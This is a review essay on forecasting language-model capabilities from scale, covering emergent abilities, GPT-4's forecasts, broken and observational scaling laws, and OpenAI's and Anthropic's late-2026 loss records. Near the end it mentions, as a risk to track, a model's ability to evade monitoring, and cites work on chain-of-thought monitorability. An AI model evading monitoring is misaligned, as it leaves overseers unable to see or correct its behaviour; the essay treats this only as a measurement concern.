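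"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability result from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Counting wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers turned the jumps into smooth improvement. Under the strict metric, with many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had listed appeared under just two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. The paper also produced a jump in image models by counting a reconstructed image as correct only if its error fell below a cutoff.

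This argument explains many jumps, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams, stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. The threshold was the same whether performance was measured by accuracy, the probability of the right answer, or the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, also lists sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the losses on single examples, and in models' internal representations. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued only that some of the claimed abilities were mirages, and had not ruled out such transitions.

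Even with a smooth metric, forecasters still need to predict whole-answer accuracy, because a user usually needs the whole answer to be right. They could predict per-token accuracy and convert it, but small errors grow in the conversion. For a hundred-token answer, a per-token accuracy of 0.98 instead of 0.99 lowers whole-answer accuracy from 0.37 to 0.13.

### GPT-4's forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success in predicting a model's performance from smaller models. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted its final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction by fitting a power law with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

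OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem. This makes early progress visible, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. The average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power of compute. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. GPT-4's result closely matched the prediction for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI published as an example. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest one.

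The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI could estimate the logarithm of the pass rate only for problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts, so its method excluded exactly the problems on which an ability might emerge. The average logarithm also does not determine the average pass rate. Pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems have the same average logarithm as 30% on both, but the average pass rate is 50% in the first case and 30% in the second.

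Scale did not predict performance on other tasks. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse. One of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Performance had fallen as models grew, and extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

### Power laws with breaks

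Caballero, Gupta and colleagues offered a formula for such reversals in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, which they presented at ME-FoMo in 2023. They let the exponent change smoothly at one or more points. With a single break, the formula is:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is a measure of scale, such as compute, y is the metric, and a is its limiting value. Well below the break at d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. Well above it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. If c₀ + c₁ is negative, the curve reverses direction, so the formula can describe a task on which models get worse and then better. Caballero and colleagues found that the formula extrapolated considerably more accurately than others on tasks in vision, language, robotics and other areas, including arithmetic tasks with late, sharp rises.

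The objection to the broken power law is that extra breaks help it fit past data more than they help it forecast new data. With one break, the law has six constants, and each further break adds three, but many families of open models come in only three to five sizes. If a break lies beyond the largest model in the fit, the fitted models may show little or no sign of it. Later evidence is mixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared the broken power law with a logistic curve on training runs outside the fit. The logistic curve had the smaller error on six of ten benchmarks, and the broken power law on the other four.

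### Observational scaling laws

More models would help to tell a jump from a steep but smooth rise. Few researchers can afford to train them, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that others had already released. They collected 77 open base models from 21 families. These could not share one compute law, because some families get much more ability out of the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues dealt with this in three steps:

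1. They took each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks, covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models, reduced the eight scores to three. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and all three together explained about 97%. The first is close to a general average, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.
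2. Within each family, these capability measures S rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute: S = θ·log C + ν. Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into ability. For the first component, the line explained over 90% of the variation within families.
3. An S-shaped curve then links the capability measures to the score on a harder task: score = σ(β·S + α), where σ is the logistic function. This link is the same for every family.

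The second step puts different model families on one scale, so Ruan and colleagues could estimate how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match any other model, even a proprietary one whose training compute is secret.

For their main test, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labeled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter because too many of the models within the original limit already had near-perfect scores. The predictions were accurate even when the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance, and they were much more accurate than predictions from compute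 alone. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and found that September that the curves still predicted the scores of 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" also made predictions for agents, models that complete a task over many rounds of action. From weaker models' scores on ordinary benchmarks, it accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two sets of agent tasks and Claude 2's on one. Programming ability had a large weight in the predictions for both sets. This is encouraging but rests on only three held-out results. The paper also predicted the gains stronger models would get on math problems from writing out their reasoning, and from taking the most common of several answers. The gain from writing out the reasoning grew much more with scale than the gain from taking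 the most common answer.

These forecasts are limited mainly by their need for benchmark scores. Predicting GPT-4's performance as an agent required GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, which nobody has before the model is trained. A developer could estimate the capability measures from compute instead, but only after training a few smaller models to fit the relationship between compute and capability for the new family. The method also assumes that test questions have not leaked into the training data and that models in one family are equally efficient. Ruan and colleagues did not cover models that are trained further on particular tasks or that use a lot of compute while answering.

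### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Performance on multiple-choice exams is hard to predict from scale, even though each answer is only a single letter or phrase. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found the reason by following individual questions through each stage of scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

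On a multiple-choice question, a model assigns the right answer a probability among all the text it could write. The scorer then divides this by the total probability of the listed options and marks the question correct if the right option has the highest probability. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the logarithm of the initial probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the division, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

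Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on how the model spreads probability among the wrong answers, as well as how much it gives the right one. For example, a model that gives the right answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.4 is correct if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.5. Changes in these probabilities do not cancel out over many questions, because the model gets a question wrong whenever any one wrong option is more probable than the right one.

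This finding corrects part of the 2023 argument about metrics. The Brier score is continuous, but it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, and switching to it did not restore the lost link with compute. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

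### How often simple laws hold

In July 2025, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had studied in 2024 to see how common predictable tasks are. The score closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, the score fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to use.

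The 61% figure shows that a forecaster cannot assume that a new task will follow a simple law, but it does not mean that 61% of tasks are unpredictable. All 46 tasks come from one set of experiments, and Lourie and colleagues counted S-shaped rises as failures of the linear law, although Ruan and colleagues had forecast several such rises.

Their second result is more troubling, because small changes in the set-up altered the trend. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure each model's loss on the same text, and the choice of that text can change the result. CoQA is a set of questions asked in conversations. When loss was measured on C4, a collection of web pages, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve on CoQA sooner than models trained on C4. The order reversed when loss was measured on computer code.

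Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used, and found that three showed different trends between the teams. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one team's results but followed a regular scaling law in the other's. The teams had used different numbers of answer options, which may matter given the role of wrong answers, but they also differed in network design and question format. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

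### Learning to forecast from past runs

Hu and colleagues responded by replacing the fixed formula with a small neural network that forecasts accuracy from the early part of a training run. Its inputs are the scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens, rather than just their average. They trained the network on 144 open training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

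After the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The network had the lower error even though the logistic curves were given the true future loss and only had to predict accuracy from it. The network also predicted which of two runs would end with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic method. It worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters and on tasks it had not been trained on.

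About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible network and the history of scores, and about 10% from the individual token probabilities. The method's main limitation is that it needs this history, so a developer has to pay for a fifth of a run before getting a forecast. The forecast can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start one. Hu and colleagues tested the method only on classification tasks, not on tasks such as writing programs.

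### What a compute budget can achieve

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high a model can score with a given pretraining budget, after the further training that usually follows. They used results from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026 to fit an S-shaped curve for the score that 98% of models should fall below at each level of compute, rather than the average score.

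To see whether the boundary lasts, they fitted it to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, for three pairs of periods ending in March 2025. The table gives their estimates for a budget of 10^24 operations, about 1.7 times Chinchilla's.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some early rise |
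| BBH | Varied hard reasoning | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition math | 54% | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A more flexible curve fitted past models slightly better but was slightly less reliable on later ones. Critics see the same weakness in curves with extra breaks. Zhang and colleagues then tested 2,400 models from outside the original data, some from as late as March 2026, and the old boundaries mostly held, except in math.

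For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period the data covers, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of each increase probably reflects longer training, because these estimates hold a model's size fixed but not its compute. The 54% in the table probably understates what a recent model can do, because that estimate combines older and newer models.

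Base models may help explain the difference between the two subjects. They already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so later training adds little, but they score far below it on math, which leaves room for better training methods to raise the score without more pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues also repeated Ruan and colleagues' principal component analysis on their own data. Three components again explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute.

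## The loss records OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026

Research on scaling laws relies mostly on open models, because the leading developers rarely publish their own models' losses. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for tracking loss across the industry. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence.

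OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own code, the kind of text it had used for its GPT-4 forecast. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models are below 0.8. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on average (geometric mean), and the model at 0.76 gave it about 47%. These losses are around half of Chinchilla's, probably because code is more repetitive than web text.

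The chart plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data but wanted to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without compute figures, outsiders can't check whether the 13 models follow a single scaling law.

### The break in early 2026

Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted the data with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between 4 and 10.

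The ratio is so uncertain partly because the earlier rate is small. That rate was also never steady. Much of the early decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss of about 0.876. The first line therefore averages an early drop and a long plateau.

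### Why a scaling law alone predicts a slowdown

Under a scaling law, loss should fall more slowly each year if compute grows at a steady rate. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the excess loss falls roughly as C^(−0.18), where C is compute. If compute grows fourfold every year, the excess loss decays exponentially, shrinking by 22% a year. An excess of 0.40 would fall by 0.09 in the first year, 0.07 in the second and 0.05 in the third.

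OpenAI's curve steepened instead. Either compute began to grow faster, or better algorithms and data made each operation more effective, or the measurement is misleading. Researchers often combine compute and efficiency into effective compute, which is the compute an older method would have needed to reach the same result.

A rough calculation of the size of the change starts from a loss of 0.90, close to the plateau, and uses the exponent of 0.18. The floor for OpenAI's code is unknown, so the table shows results for three possible values.

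| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute for a fall of 0.022 | Yearly growth for a fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 16 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 59 times |

The exponent comes from web text and older models, so these figures are only rough. Still, the slow period looks at least as odd as the fast one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. That is an efficiency gain of about three to four times a year, not counting growth in compute. With a floor of 0.5, a threefold gain would have lowered the loss by about 0.07 a year, three times the rate METR found before 2026. OpenAI may have used some of its efficiency gains to make models cheaper to run instead of better at prediction.

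### A backlog of research

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, proposed a simple explanation for both periods, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied everything it had learned in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. That is enough time for another large training run, since outside estimates put such runs at three to four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis, without claiming that it is definitely what happened, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

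A backlog could explain most or all of the fall, even without larger training runs. Efficiency gains of threefold a year multiply to ninefold over two years. Applied all at once to a loss of 0.90, they would lower it by 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the floor. METR's faster rate amounts to a fall of about 0.12 between February and November 2026. If a backlog is the explanation, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used it up, unless compute grows fast enough to replace it.

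Much of such a backlog could consist of better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of recipe (the network design, the training algorithm and its settings) and training text, using one published recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, the better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and the better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

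In a scaling law, a gain of this kind shifts the whole curve. If the same factors applied to loss, with an exponent of 0.18, the data improvements would cut excess loss by 36% and the recipe improvements would cut it by 21%. Patel and Han measured scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss, because it is hard to compare models trained on different text by their loss on any one collection of text.

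Their experiment probably understates the value of better recipes at large scale. The two factors multiply to a 44-fold gain over six years, or only about 1.9 times a year. Patel and Han point out that many advances in model design mattered because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured in an experiment with small models. They also suspect that large models gain less from careful filtering, since they have the capacity to learn from messier text.

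### AI-assisted research

AI systems that speed up research could also steepen the curve. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that capabilities had recently been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

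If research at OpenAI also went twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would become ninefold. That would be enough to explain the 2026 fall in loss if the floor is 0.3, but not if it is 0.5, unless compute also grew. Pachocki expects the larger effect to come later, writing that pretraining could see a rapid series of fundamental advances as soon as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics.

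METR's finding about Anthropic also has another possible explanation. nostalgebraist, in a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, noted that growth in OpenAI's capability scores had already sped up by about the same factor in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. That speed-up came with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Anthropic may have reached the same stage a year later.

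### Problems with the measurement

OpenAI's loss could also have changed for reasons unrelated to ability. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer tokens, each of them harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, the loss of an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to 0.96, an increase equal to more than two years of progress at the old rate. An uncorrected switch could therefore have hidden improvement in 2024 and made the plateau look flatter. It would not explain the fall in 2026,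 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

The small test set is less worrying for the trend, because every model is tested on the same code and an unusually easy or hard sample affects them all similarly. A bias toward newer models would matter more. Ord has also objected that recent models are trained with more emphasis on code, which would lower their loss on code faster than on other text.

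Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested whether the choice of text used to measure loss matters for open models. He measured their base models' loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The three measures correlated strongly, and his results barely changed with the one he used. This is only indirect evidence against Ord's objection about code, because OpenAI's training data could be more heavily weighted toward code than that of open models.

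### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models since the first Claude in 2023. The curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model's loss is sharply lower.

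Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not the values. In an updated analysis, Cotra and Denain found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. They suggest this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

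This is some of the best evidence for gw's explanation. A delay at OpenAI would produce a plateau and then a catch-up at OpenAI alone, whereas faster research across the industry should steepen both companies' curves. The acceleration was weaker at Anthropic, so both causes may have contributed.

Greater compute alone probably doesn't explain Anthropic's progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in a single training run, and many used far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That ceiling is about 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla more than four years earlier.

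### More capability at the same loss

Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because developers measure it on the base model, before reinforcement learning, so it misses what that stage adds. He compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
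| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, which taught OpenAI's o-series models to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

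Loss still carries a lot of information about capability. Ivanov predicted the original Epoch index scores of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using only the base model's loss and the release date. Together they explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (range 35% to 75%) of the pace of the best open models. Lower loss probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement.

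The timing of the gains is harder to reconcile with the loss records. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on the Epoch index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. OpenAI's loss was on its plateau at the time. The loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, but the Epoch index shows no matching change in trend. Neither does the METR Capability Index, which was used in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

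In a METR research note of December 5, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation. Loss measures how well a model predicts a single token, but on most benchmarks a model can write many tokens before it answers. Models differ in how well they use those tokens, and getting better at this can raise scores while the loss hardly changes. At OpenAI, the balance between lower loss and better use of tokens has shifted over time. Progress in reasoning could have raised the index while pretraining stood still, with pretraining accounting for some of the gains in 2026. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

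One could test the hypothesis by measuring what models can do without writing out their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered evidence that a base model's loss correlates strongly with the finished model's performance under that restriction. If METR is right, scores on such tests should show a break in early 2026, even though the general indices do not.

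### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable. Kaplan also expects a limit to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and AI's contribution to research alongside loss. If Ivanov's results carry over to closed models, which he thinks is far from certain, capping loss could at most halve the speed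 of progress.
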